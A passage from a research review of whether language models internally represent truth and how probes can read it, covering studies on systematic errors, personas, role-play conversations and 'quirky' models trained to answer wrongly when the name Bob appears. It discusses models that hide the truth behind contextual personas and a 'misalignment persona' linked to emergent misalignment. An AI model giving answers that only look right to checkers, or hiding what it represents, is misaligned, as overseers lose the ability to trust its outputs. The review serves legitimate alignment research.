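| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Pythia learned facts fastest early in training, while the probe and the extra uncertainty improved more gradually. But the two phases overlapped, with the probe improving while Pythia was still learning facts, perhaps because new facts kept appearing throughout training. Layer normalization also did not seem to create the truth direction in Pythia, where the direction built up over many layers. The small network therefore shows one way a truth direction can arise, and larger models may have others.

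A more important limit for the question of salience is that the "true" attribute in this work is the one that the training texts usually give. If most texts named Sydney as the capital of Australia, the network would memorize Sydney and presumably group "Australia, Canberra" with the false examples. The errors were also random, so they had no pattern that could compete with the truth.

### Learning from problems answered both ways

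Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared random errors with systematic ones. The experiments were based on the idea that predicting text well amounts to compressing it. Correct solutions follow from a few short rules, while a model has to memorize random errors one by one. But a consistent false rule might be as easy to compress as the truth.

Krestnikov trained models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the errors were random. For example, $3(2x+5) - 4x$ simplifies to $2x + 15$, but the wrong solution might end in $2x + 11$. In the other version, one false rule produced every wrong solution to a given type of problem. One such rule multiplies only the first term in a bracket, which turns $3(2x+5)$ into $6x + 5$.

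Earlier studies usually checked whether a model gave the correct answer a higher probability than one particular wrong answer. A model can pass this test without preferring the truth at all. Suppose it copies the frequencies in its training data, with 50% for the correct answer and the other 50% spread evenly over ten possible errors. The correct answer then beats each error by 50% to 5%. Krestnikov's main measure adds up every error that the data generator could have produced:

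$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model that only copies frequencies scores exactly 50%, no matter how many errors are possible. The table compares this share with the older pairwise test.

| Parameters | Share, random errors | Pairwise test, random errors | Share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
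| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

Only the largest of these models favored the correct answer over random errors, and by much less than the pairwise test suggested. Small models also put some probability on answers they have never seen, so their low shares don't mean that they preferred errors. On a related dataset with no errors, where the share should be 100%, the smallest model scored 64.1% and the largest 99.7%. In a second dataset, where each problem appeared with either a correct or a wrong solution, a preference for the truth appeared from 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

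Against one false rule, no model favored the correct answer. The shares fell slightly below 50%, largely because the wrong solutions were a little shorter and models tend to give shorter texts higher probability. When both solutions had the same length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

Frequency also matters much more when the errors follow a rule. With four random errors for every correct solution, copying frequencies would give the correct answer a 20% share, but the model with 86 million parameters gave it 36.1%. When the errors followed a single false rule, the smallest model followed the majority. It preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions used the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did.

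Krestnikov then trained larger models with a newer design and tested them on problems they hadn't seen. These runs included a condition between random errors and errors that follow a single rule. Each wrong answer to a multiplication problem was the correct product plus one of ten fixed offsets, selected by the last digit of one number in the problem. A model could learn this pattern, though less easily than a single rule. The table gives the correct answer's share in each condition.

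| Parameters | Random errors | One false rule | Error that depends on one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% | 44.7% |
| 474 million | 54.9% | 49.9% | 43.4% |
| 1.12 billion | 55.5% | 49.5% | 43.8% |
| 2.16 billion | 54.5% | 50.7% | 43.1% |
| 3.08 billion | 56.6% | 49.3% | 43.7% |

Making the models seven times larger barely changed these results. The advantage over random errors stayed at 5 to 7 points, and the false rule did about as well as the truth at every size. Network design may matter too, since an older type of model with 413 million parameters scored only 51.2% against random errors.

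The drop below 50% in the last column is harder to interpret. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had the largest share, about 43%, compared with about 24% for the wrong answer chosen by the digit and about a third for all other wrong answers combined. Krestnikov's saved results aren't enough to tell whether the models shifted toward the false system or were just less sure of the correct answer. When the offset depended on two or three digits, which made the pattern harder to learn, the correct answer's share rose to about 49%. When it depended on a calculation that the models never learned, the share was 54.8%, about the same as with random errors.

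Krestnikov withdrew three claims from the first version of the paper: that models favor the truth more strongly when the false system takes longer to describe, that the truth does worse than chance against a coherent false rule, and that the preference for truth over random errors appears at every size. The first claim had seemed to follow from an experiment that picked one of several false rules at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised accuracy on the pairwise test from 47% to 79%. But the correct answer's share of the probability went from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the apparent gain came from splitting the false probability between two answers. Another experiment used a single false rule with a growing table of constants to memorize. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share fell from 55.6% with one constant to 51.3% with 64, whereas the claim implied that it would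 rise. Compression still motivates the work, but no experiment in the paper confirms that it causes the preference for truth.

The version with one constant is also an exception to the main finding. It uses a single, consistent false rule, yet the correct answer got more than half the probability at every model size, including 62.6% in the smallest. The rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct, which might be relevant, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation. A false rule can therefore be consistent and still get less probability than the correct one.

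It is also uncertain how far results from synthetic maths apply to ordinary text. Calculating the share requires a complete list of possible errors, which is available for generated problems but rarely for prose. Krestnikov altered Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, for instance by changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered text gave the original paragraph a higher probability in only 46–49% of pairs. The equivalent test with random replacements was uninformative, because a model that merely copied frequencies would give the original a higher probability in almost every pair.

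All these models are tiny by current standards, and the larger ones were trained on less than half of their data. Krestnikov measured the probabilities of answers and didn't look for truth directions in the activations. A model that must reproduce two equally regular sets of answers probably represents both, but these experiments don't show which would be more prominent.

### Which human errors are irregular?

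Krestnikov's results suggest that learning to predict text favors regular patterns, whether or not they are true, and that truth has an advantage only where the competing errors are irregular. If so, how prominent truth becomes in a model trained on human writing would depend on how regular people's errors are.

Some human errors, such as typing slips, arithmetic mistakes and misremembered dates, rarely repeat in the same form. Weak chess players also blunder in many different ways, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that a model can benefit from this. They trained models to predict moves in games between people whose chess ratings were below a fixed limit. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 or 1300 reached a rating of about 1500 when they almost always played the move to which they assigned the highest probability.

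Suppose that 30 of 100 players find the best move in a position and the other 70 split evenly among ten worse moves. The best move gets 30 votes and each of the others gets seven, so the most probable move is better than what most of the players chose. But if 40 of the 70 choose the same worse move, that move becomes the most probable. The model must also choose its most probable move to get this benefit. In a simplified setting, Zhang and colleagues proved that a model that reproduces the players' moves in their original proportions can't do better than the best player.

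However, a model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves played from common positions in this dataset. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 isn't just a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. If so, averaging can remove beginners' blunders but not the misunderstandings that better players share. They also stress that their results give no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the ability of human experts.

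Many errors outside chess are also shared. For example, suppose a bat and a ball cost \$1.10 together, and the bat costs \$1.00 more than the ball. People often say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. This error follows a rule, which is to subtract the difference from the total. The correct rule also halves the result, so the false rule is just as regular and one step shorter.

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested variants of this problem on saved versions of OLMo3, a family of open models. The 7-billion-parameter model mostly kept giving the intuitive wrong answer on two of three types of puzzle. The 32-billion-parameter model got them right more often, but repeatedly switched back to the intuitive answer as training went on.

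Wen, Wu and colleagues found similar switching when they set truth against what sounds true. They first showed the model labeled claims that were obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", marked false. The model then had to judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. The obvious examples fit "true" and "sounds true" equally well, just as the easy questions about the diamond fit both the direct translator and the human simulator. Performance on the later claims rose and fell during training, while performance on standard benchmarks was stable. The researchers suspect that general patterns compete for limited capacity with shallow ones that the model learned earlier, and that recent training data may determine which prevail. If they are right, more training doesn't steadily strengthen truth relative to what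 sounds true.

Copying can turn an irregular error into a shared one. A misremembered date in a popular book starts as one person's mistake but becomes the usual answer if a thousand websites repeat it. In Krestnikov's experiments with one false rule, a 60% majority was enough to make the false solution the favorite in most pairs.

Real falsehoods, however, have to coexist with a great deal of other text. Someone who applies a false rule of arithmetic will sooner or later get a bill that doesn't add up. Krestnikov added such cross-checks to the problems with coherent errors. The smallest models then preferred the correct solution in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 47.2% without the checks. This result is only suggestive, because it relies on the pairwise test and Krestnikov didn't measure the correct answer's share. But it fits the idea that a false system does worst when it regularly conflicts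 with facts the model also has to predict.

Beliefs that people can rarely check are less often contradicted by evidence. In 1930, most geologists thought that the continents didn't move. Their errors were consistent because they shared a theory, and for a model trained on their writings, that theory would have been as regular a pattern as any truth in the textbooks. Such shared errors may be especially likely to survive on the questions for which researchers want unsupervised elicitation.

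## How models represent what others believe

A model trained on geology texts from both 1930 and 1980 has to predict text by authors who disagree about whether the continents move, so it can't rely on a single set of beliefs. An author who has just explained mountains as the result of the earth cooling and shrinking is unlikely to appeal to moving plates a page later, and a model that has inferred which theory the author holds can predict that page better.

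Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that writers' beliefs and aims shape each sentence in nearly all the text that models learn from, though models never see those beliefs and aims directly.

### Working out who is writing

Andreas built a small example, an encyclopedia in which a single author writes each article. Authors of type A believe one set of statements and authors of type B believe another. A third type believes both sets, contradictions included. The three types are equally common, and the articles don't say which type wrote them. Suppose that the two sets are the same size and don't overlap. If the first $n$ statements in an article all come from A's set, then

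$$P(\text{type A}) = \frac{2^n}{2^n+1}$$

because an author who believes both sets had only a one-in-two chance of choosing from A's set each time. After one statement the probability is 67%, and after five it is 97%. This helps with prediction straight away. Before the article begins, the next statement is equally likely to come from either set. After one statement from A's set, the chance that the second comes from there too is 83%.

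Andreas trained a small pre-transformer network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each. A linear probe on its activations at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. If each statement is one token, this is close to the best possible accuracy, because one in 16 authors who believe everything will draw their first five statements from the same set by chance. The information also affected what the network wrote. When Andreas started it with the average activations from A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

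Nothing in this encyclopedia makes A's statements truer than B's, and the network has no view of its own about which are right. Andreas thinks real models are in a similar position. If the people who wrote the training text disagree, we have no reason to expect the model as a whole to believe any particular claim, and only the authors it models have beliefs. On that view, a base model may have no stance of its own, and unsupervised elicitation could at best find the stance of a well-informed author. But in real text, unlike in the encyclopedia, some false beliefs conflict with facts that the model also has to predict.

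Real models also infer a text's author less reliably. Given a sentence whose narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, a version of GPT-3 added that the mother always made it for them in childhood. Still, a hint about the author can change a model's answers substantially, even when it contains no information about the questions. In an experiment that Andreas reviews, a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful professor raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from about 38% to 58%, while a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%.

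### Truth as the habit of a group of authors

No author in the training text is right about everything, so a model with a general notion of truth must have connected authors who are reliable on different topics, such as vaccines and elections. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the model connects them through shared features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. The paper defines "truthful" as consistent with what most experts in a field accept. If this account is right, a model learns truth as the persona of reliable sources, and it can learn the personas of other groups in the same way.

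Joshi and colleagues first tested Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, on TruthfulQA. A probe that read only the activations from the question predicted somewhat better than chance whether the answer would be truthful. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was about 65%. Alpaca hadn't started its answer yet, so the probe probably detected the style of the question or a false assumption in it, as they acknowledge.

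They then trained Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on questions about unrelated facts. According to an automated judge, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia questions didn't help. Training on a fifth of the dataset worked as well as training on four fifths, which suggests that the training brought out something the model already had.

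However, a model could exploit regularities in TruthfulQA, such as "no" often being the right answer. Joshi and colleagues therefore also used 83 questions about misconceptions from another source. Training on truthful answers raised the score on these questions only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. The effect of training on false answers carried over more clearly, lowering the score to 31%.

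The researchers had more control in an artificial setting, where they trained a small transformer on arithmetic problems written by several named agents. Each symbol had two possible meanings, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true. For example, combining 3 and 2 with one symbol might give 5 (addition) or 1 (subtraction). For every symbol, truthful agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents used it at most 20%.

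The network was also shown some new agents using three of the four symbols. For the fourth, it predicted that a truthful new agent would use the true meaning and an untruthful one the false meaning. This generalization failed when each of the original agents was truthful about only two symbols, with little overlap between agents. The network then predicted that the most truthful new agent would use the false meaning for the fourth symbol, because the original agent most similar to it did so. The training data still included the true meaning of every symbol, but nothing linked those meanings to one another.

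Joshi and colleagues also checked whether the network computes only the answer the current agent would give. They trained one probe to read the true answer, and another to read the false answer, from the activations just before the network wrote its answer. For the most untruthful agent, the probes recovered the true answer 93% of the time and the false answer 96% of the time. For the most truthful agent, the figures were 100% and 79%. Control probes for unrelated operations scored between 24% and 48%. The activations therefore contained both answers whichever agent was speaking, and the persona presumably determined which one the network wrote.

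Little in this setup would lead a label-free method to favor the true answers, since they were "true" only because the researchers had labelled them so. The true and false answers were also about equally hard to compute. In real text, truth would need some advantage over competing features. Reliable authors might write more, agree with each other more, or hold beliefs that are simpler to model. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether truthful answers are simpler.

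Their hypothesis is also discouraging for questions beyond human knowledge. If a model learns truth from a group of truthful authors, it shouldn't be able to extend that notion of truth to contexts where the training text contains no truthful statements.

### A character's belief and the facts of the story

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked in Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, for two stances on the same claim, that of an all-knowing observer and that of a character in a story. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers added a claim, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", without asking whether it was true or who believed it. An all-knowing observer would accept this claim in both versions, but Noor would accept it only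 in the version where she sees the swap.

Researchers trained a linear probe on each of the model's attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a text to another. The best probe predicted the observer's verdicts with 97.8% accuracy, and many others came close. The best probe for the character's verdicts reached 78.3%, and most were no better than chance.

A probe that detected only the facts of the story would have scored 50% rather than 78%, because it would be right about Noor whenever she saw the swap and wrong whenever she missed it. The best probe scored 81% on stories in which the character knew what had happened and 76% on the others. Zhu and colleagues also trained probes to give both verdicts at once. The best of these picked the right combination out of four 79% of the time, whereas a probe that detected only the facts would again score 50%.

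Mistral therefore represents Noor's beliefs even when the prompt contains no question about them, although probes can read the facts much more easily. Probes with an extra layer did better than linear probes, so linear probes may miss some of what the model represents about her.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether these representations affect the model's answers by shifting the activations of selected heads while the model answered questions about what a character believed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the character had seen the change ("saw") and when the character had missed it ("missed"), along with the percentage of stories for which the model got both versions right ("both").

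| Shift in activations | Mistral: saw | Mistral: missed | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: saw | DeepSeek: missed | DeepSeek: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Toward "the character believes it" | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Away from "it is true" | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| Toward "the character believes it, but it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

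Without intervention, Mistral usually answered with the facts when it should have given the character's mistaken belief. Strengthening only the representation of the character's belief made no difference, possibly because the representation of the facts had a stronger effect. Using the direction that contrasted the two perspectives doubled Mistral's score on mistaken beliefs.

DeepSeek, another 7-billion-parameter model, also did better after this shift when the character held a mistaken belief, but worse when the character knew the facts. The share of stories with both answers right hardly changed, so the shift may mostly have pushed DeepSeek toward one kind of answer. In Mistral, the direction also raised the score on a different set of false-belief questions from 64% to 71% and left performance on a broad test of knowledge almost unchanged.

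The facts were much easier to read than the character's mistake, which is encouraging for unsupervised elicitation. But the story states the facts explicitly, and the mistake belongs to a character who is new to the model. A popular misconception may have appeared in thousands of training texts, which could make it far more prominent than Noor's belief about the milk.

### Reading the truth while Bob is answering

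*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) studied models trained to give wrong answers in some contexts, whereas the model that read the stories about Noor was not trained to hide the facts. Each quirky model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make errors that followed simple rules when it contained "Bob". With "Bob" in the prompt, for example, a model called a review positive if it contained any of about 2,000 positive words, and accepted a sum if the first digit of its result was one too high. The researchers trained eight base models separately on each of 12 datasets, which produced 96 models.

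Before running the experiments, they considered three hypotheses about how a model might represent Alice's and Bob's knowledge:

- **Context-dependent knowledge.** The model represents a persona's verdicts only when that persona is present. While Bob is answering, the activations don't contain the truth in a form that a probe can read directly.
- **Context-independent knowledge.** The verdicts of every persona are present in every context, so a probe could read Alice's verdicts while Bob is answering.
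- **The "chameleon" hypothesis.** Only one central set of verdicts is present everywhere, and the model adjusts its output to fit the current character. The central verdicts might be the truth or the views of some typical persona. Mallen and colleagues thought this could happen if a few personas account for much of the knowledge in the training text.

The main test was to train a probe on Alice's contexts and apply it to Bob's. A probe that had learned to track the model's upcoming answer would reproduce Bob's errors, while one that had learned to track something closer to the truth would still give Alice's answers.

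The researchers measured success as the share of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts that a probe closed. On hard questions, Bob's verdicts had an AUROC of 0.53 when checked against the truth, and Alice's had 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79 in Bob's contexts, closing about three quarters of the gap. The table compares this probe, which learned from labelled contrast pairs, with the two label-free methods described earlier. The last three columns show results for probes trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones.

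| Probe | Alice to Bob, all models | Easy to hard, all models | Easy to hard, Mistral 7B, one prompt wording | Easy to hard, Mistral 7B, varied wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 89% | 75% | 87% | 83% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% | 67% | −1% |
| PCA | 66% | 54% | 59% | 6% |

These results are strong evidence that a model still represents the truth when Alice is absent. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe directly on Bob's contexts with correct labels, the probe closed 98% of the gap, so the truth was almost as readable when the model gave Bob's answers as when it gave Alice's.

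The last column shows why this isn't enough for a label-free method. When the researchers varied the wording of the prompts, the probe trained with labels still closed 83% of the gap, but CCS and PCA closed almost none of it. Mistral must still have represented the truth, because the labelled probe could read it, but the changes in wording presumably made some other feature more salient. CCS and PCA recovered much of their performance when every prompt ended by asking whether a clearly marked statement was factually correct.

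The label-free methods also did worse when trained on all the questions instead of only Alice's easy ones, even though the ability to use questions without known answers is supposed to be their main advantage. Trained on all the questions, CCS closed just 15% of the gap and PCA 36% across all models. CCS and PCA rarely switched to predicting Bob's answers, and if they worked in Alice's contexts, they usually worked in Bob's too. Supervised probes were less predictable, especially in later layers, where they sometimes followed whatever the model was about to write.

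It is harder to tell whether Bob's verdicts are also present everywhere or whether the truth has a special, central place. Mallen and colleagues ran the test in reverse, training probes on Bob's answers in his own contexts and applying them in Alice's. These probes didn't follow the model's output either, which suggests that something like Bob's verdicts remains readable when Alice is answering. That fits the hypothesis that every persona's verdicts are always present, but the simplicity of Bob's rules allows another explanation. A model may well represent that a review contains positive words even if it was never trained on Bob's answers.

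A similar doubt applies to Alice. Because her answers are always correct, a probe for "what Alice would say" gives the same verdicts as a probe for "what is true". The models had also received only light additional training, most of which left their original weights unchanged. Retraining all the weights reduced the best probe's share of the gap from 76% to 69%.

Mallen and colleagues point out a more worrying case that their setup doesn't cover. A model might always rely on something other than the truth that matches the truth on every question people can check, as the human simulator does in the story about the diamond. There would then be no trustworthy Alice to train the probe on.

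### How many stances at once?

Burns disagrees with Farquhar and colleagues about how many stances compete with truth, partly because they ask different questions. Burns asks what a model computes when given an ordinary question. The model may benefit from representing whether an answer is true and whether people would think it true. It would rarely benefit from representing whether Bill Gates in particular would think so, unless the prompt mentions him. Burns usually imagines two to eight candidates for the model's own beliefs, although he thinks even about a thousand might be manageable.

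Farquhar and colleagues base their argument on what helps predict text across the whole internet, and add that language models have room for many features. That is plausible, but a model could represent a thousand stances and still activate only a few of them on any one text.

In the astrologer example, suppose (with invented numbers) that astrologers write one in 1,000 of the texts that mention planets, and that knowing an astrologer's verdicts saves 3 bits in predicting a text by an astrologer. Computing those verdicts on every text that mentions planets would save an average of 0.003 bits per text. A model could get nearly all of that saving by computing them only after a text first mentions a horoscope. Popular beliefs are useful much more often, so they are better candidates for a model to compute by default.

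A critic of Burns's proposal suggested that the number of consistent directions could be astronomically large even if the model computes few stances. Suppose a model stores claims about climate, diet and history along three separate directions, each positive for true claims and negative for false ones. Adding the three gives a truth direction. Reversing the sign for diet before adding gives another direction that is just as consistent under negation but wrong about every diet claim. Three groups of claims allow $2^3 = 8$ such combinations, and 300 groups would allow $2^{300}$.

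Some of these combinations would fail stricter tests. A direction that accepts false claims about diet and rejects true ones would reject a true claim about vitamins, yet accept the same claim joined by "and" to a false one. Another participant in the discussion replied that a model can't use an exponential number of features, because its parameter count limits how much it can store. Both points can be right, since a probe can find combinations that the model never uses. Joshi and colleagues' hypothesis suggests one way truth could stand out from the other combinations. If reliable authors share a persona, that persona could link the true claims about climate, diet and history in the model, and nothing comparable would link true claims about two subjects with false claims about the third.

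The experiments provide more evidence about what models can represent when someone in the text holds a belief than about what they compute by default. The story about Noor, for example, states whether she saw the swap. Farquhar and colleagues found that label-free methods could return the opinion of a character called Alice (a different Alice from Mallen's), but the prompt stated or implied that opinion. They also caution that their probe may not have tracked her belief. When the prompt stated her opinion, the probe could have succeeded by detecting only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in it matched the word in the answer.

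There is narrower evidence about which stances a model represents by default, without a cue. The arithmetic network computed both the true and the false answer regardless of who was speaking, but it was tiny and each sum had only two answers. In Mallen and colleagues' models, the truth could still be read when only Bob was present, so at least one useful stance can persist without a cue. None of these experiments gave a model plain factual questions, with no characters or opinions, and then looked for the verdicts of political groups, cultures or famous people, so they don't settle whether Burns is right that only a few stances are active on such questions.

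Even if Burns is right, people would also want to use unsupervised elicitation on conversations and long documents, where users, quoted sources and fictional characters all have their own beliefs. Burns's proposal to list the candidates would be harder to carry out with more active stances.

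## What happens to the truth direction when a model plays a role

Suppose a researcher finds a truth direction using plain factual questions, then applies it halfway through a long chat in which the model has been speaking as an astrologer. The claim "Mars governs your career" will score low if the direction still tracks the facts, but high if it tracks what the astrologer would believe. In the second case, the researcher will mistake the astrologer's view for the model's own.

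In Mallen and colleagues' quirky models, probes trained on Alice's contexts often still tracked the truth in Bob's contexts. But Bob was only a name in a short prompt, and his errors followed simple rules. A real conversation can build up a character over many messages, and those messages may be about the same claims that someone would want to check.

### Opposite day

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows a truth direction through several conversations in Gemma 3 27B, a post-trained model from Google. The researchers wrote yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and turned each into a contrast pair. They trained a probe on the activations at the answer word to predict whether the answer was correct. Because they supplied both answers, they could see how the model represented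 each, including the one it wouldn't have given.

They summarized the results as a margin:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^+$ is the correct answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^-$ is the wrong one. A question adds 5 to the margin if the correct answer scores 3 and the wrong one −2, and subtracts 5 if those scores are swapped. A negative margin means the probe tends to score wrong answers higher than correct ones.

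In the first test, a scripted user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. The scripted model played along and answered two questions wrong, stating for instance that the earth is about a million times larger than the sun. Before this exchange, the probe cleanly separated correct from wrong answers to new science questions. The announcement alone weakened the separation considerably, and the two wrong answers reversed it. Gemma's own accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99% to 12%. A probe for ethical judgments also reversed, and Qwen3 14B, a model from another company, showed the same pattern.

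The probe may never have tracked truth. Post-training teaches a model to answer factual questions correctly, so the true answer is nearly always the one the situation calls for. The two differ on opposite day, so Lampinen and colleagues trained a more robust probe by adding opposite-day versions of the training questions while still labelling the answers by the facts. A probe that detected only the expected answer would get those versions wrong, so training had to find a direction that worked in both settings.

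### Conversations that reverse one topic

The researchers also tested the sturdier probe on two longer conversations. In one, taken from an earlier study, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma hadn't written either conversation, but the researchers presented the chatbot's messages as Gemma's own. At various points, they tested the probe on general facts and on questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

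The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same throughout, but the margin for questions about the topic turned negative in both conversations. This reversal appeared in every part of the network where truth could be read reliably, starting about a third of the way through. Gemma's answers followed a similar pattern, as the table shows.

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakra conversation |
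|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What Gemma is | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The researchers added the chakra conversation partly because its "correct" answers should be less open to dispute than those about a model's consciousness. The reversal occurred in that conversation too, and also when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, so the borrowed text wasn't the cause.

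In another script, two language models argue about whether they are conscious. As Gemma took each side in turn, the scores for the same questions swung back and forth. The effect of the chakra conversation was also partly reversible. Lampinen and colleagues added one exchange in which the user tells the chatbot it has been under evaluation and asks it to review its replies, and the chatbot criticizes them. The scores then moved substantially back toward the correct answers, though the margin didn't become positive again.

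Fiction changed the truth direction far less than the conversations had. The direction barely changed when the user asked for a story and got one about a civilization inside the sun. It changed somewhat more when the story was about a language model that becomes conscious. It seems to matter whether the text puts the model itself in the role.

Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the direction reflects the role Gemma is playing, and that the reversals aren't deeper changes in what it knows or believes. The two-sided argument is their best evidence, since a lasting change of belief wouldn't reverse with every message. However, they tested only a few conversations, and they can't rule out that asking a question itself changes the role. The results also concern only one fixed direction, so Gemma might still have represented the right answers about chakras in a way this probe couldn't read.

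CCS was more fragile than the labelled probes. The researchers ran it 100 times and kept the 70 probes that classified at least 90% of new general questions correctly without a preceding conversation. Those probes usually did better than chance on the consciousness and chakra questions too. After a long conversation, they often scored at or below chance on questions about its topic, and many did worse than chance even on general facts, which the labelled probe could still classify.

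Interventions were similarly unreliable. Shifting Gemma's activations along a particular direction before the answer made it answer "Yes" more often. After the chakra conversation, the same shift made it answer "No" more often to questions about chakras, but after the consciousness conversation it still made "Yes" more frequent.

### Giving a model Darwin's beliefs

A character can also come from a short prompt or from training. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B fifteen historical personas. Ten were individuals, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they collected 120 false claims the person would probably have believed and 120 false claims on similar topics the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would probably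 have believed that light travels through an invisible aether. The two sets should score about the same on the truth direction if the persona doesn't affect it, and the first set should score higher if the direction reflects the persona's beliefs.

They produced the personas in several ways. The two lightest methods gave the model either a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) describing the character, or up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life that never gave the name. A heavier method, fine-tuning, trained the model further on 300 answers in the character's voice. The heaviest, character training, taught the model from a written account of the character's voice and worldview, and then from introspective texts written in character. For comparison, they also trained models on bad medical advice. Narrow training of this kind can make a model's answers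 harmful on many unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

The system prompt made Llama identify as the character in every test, but the truth direction moved only slightly toward the character's beliefs. Scores fell for false claims whether or not the character would have believed them, but they fell less for the claims it would have believed. This held for all fifteen personas. The two kinds of claim still had similar scores, and the character's beliefs stayed on the false side.

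Sturgeon and colleagues compared the trained models by rescaling each probe's output so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. To test how firmly each model held to the false claims, they inserted a claim into the model's side of a conversation, had the user reply that many experts disagree, and recorded how often the model defended the claim. They also asked a separate question whose answer depended on the claim and checked whether the model reasoned as if the claim were true. The table gives the results for Llama.

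| Training | Shift toward "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character's answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

On Qwen, the shifts were smaller but came in the same order, at +0.04, +0.09 and +0.15. The models defended the claims 17%, 42% and 43% of the time, respectively.

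After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama spoke fluently as Darwin but readily gave up his mistaken beliefs when challenged, often while staying in character. When a claim was true and the character would have accepted it, Llama defended it 65% of the time, so it wasn't yielding to every challenge. Llama was more likely to defend false claims with higher truth scores, though the link was weak. The defence rate was about 27% for false claims one standard deviation above the average score and 7% for those one standard deviation below it.

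The three shifts in the table don't measure quite the same thing. The +0.28 shift is for claims that deny atrocities or praise the people who committed them, and no historical persona was chosen for believing such claims. The average shift across all thirteen categories of claim in that experiment was about +0.11, and the shift for ordinary facts was +0.01. The 56% defence rate covers all thirteen categories, and these models also defended false claims about ordinary facts at high rates. Some of their persistence therefore seems to be a general tendency to defend what they have said, with no matching change in the truth direction.

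The +0.12 shift for character training was measured at layer 30 of Llama's 80 layers, where probes trained on plain sentences did no better than chance once the sentences appeared in chat format. At layer 56, where such a probe reached an AUROC of 0.92, the shift was +0.20. The gap between character training and fine-tuning looks solid, since fine-tuning produced no comparable shift at layer 56. The gap between character training and bad medical advice is less certain, because the +0.28 for bad medical advice also comes from layer 56 and is much closer to +0.20 than to +0.12.

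Character training also made Llama 37.5 percentage points more likely to deny modern facts that the character would have rejected. The truth direction changed too. The directions of new truth probes trained after character training had an average cosine similarity of only 0.40 with the original, compared with 0.82 after ordinary fine-tuning. Using the original probe throughout would have shown a much smaller shift.

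Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning points a model toward a character it already contains, while training on bad medical advice partly changes its worldview. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) instead links emergent misalignment, in experiments on Qwen2.5, to the strengthening of one specific "misalignment persona" direction, which the base model can already contain without acting on it. If that is right, training on bad medical advice may also bring out a character that stays active whatever the prompt.

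### Is "Darwin would agree" separate from "this is true"?

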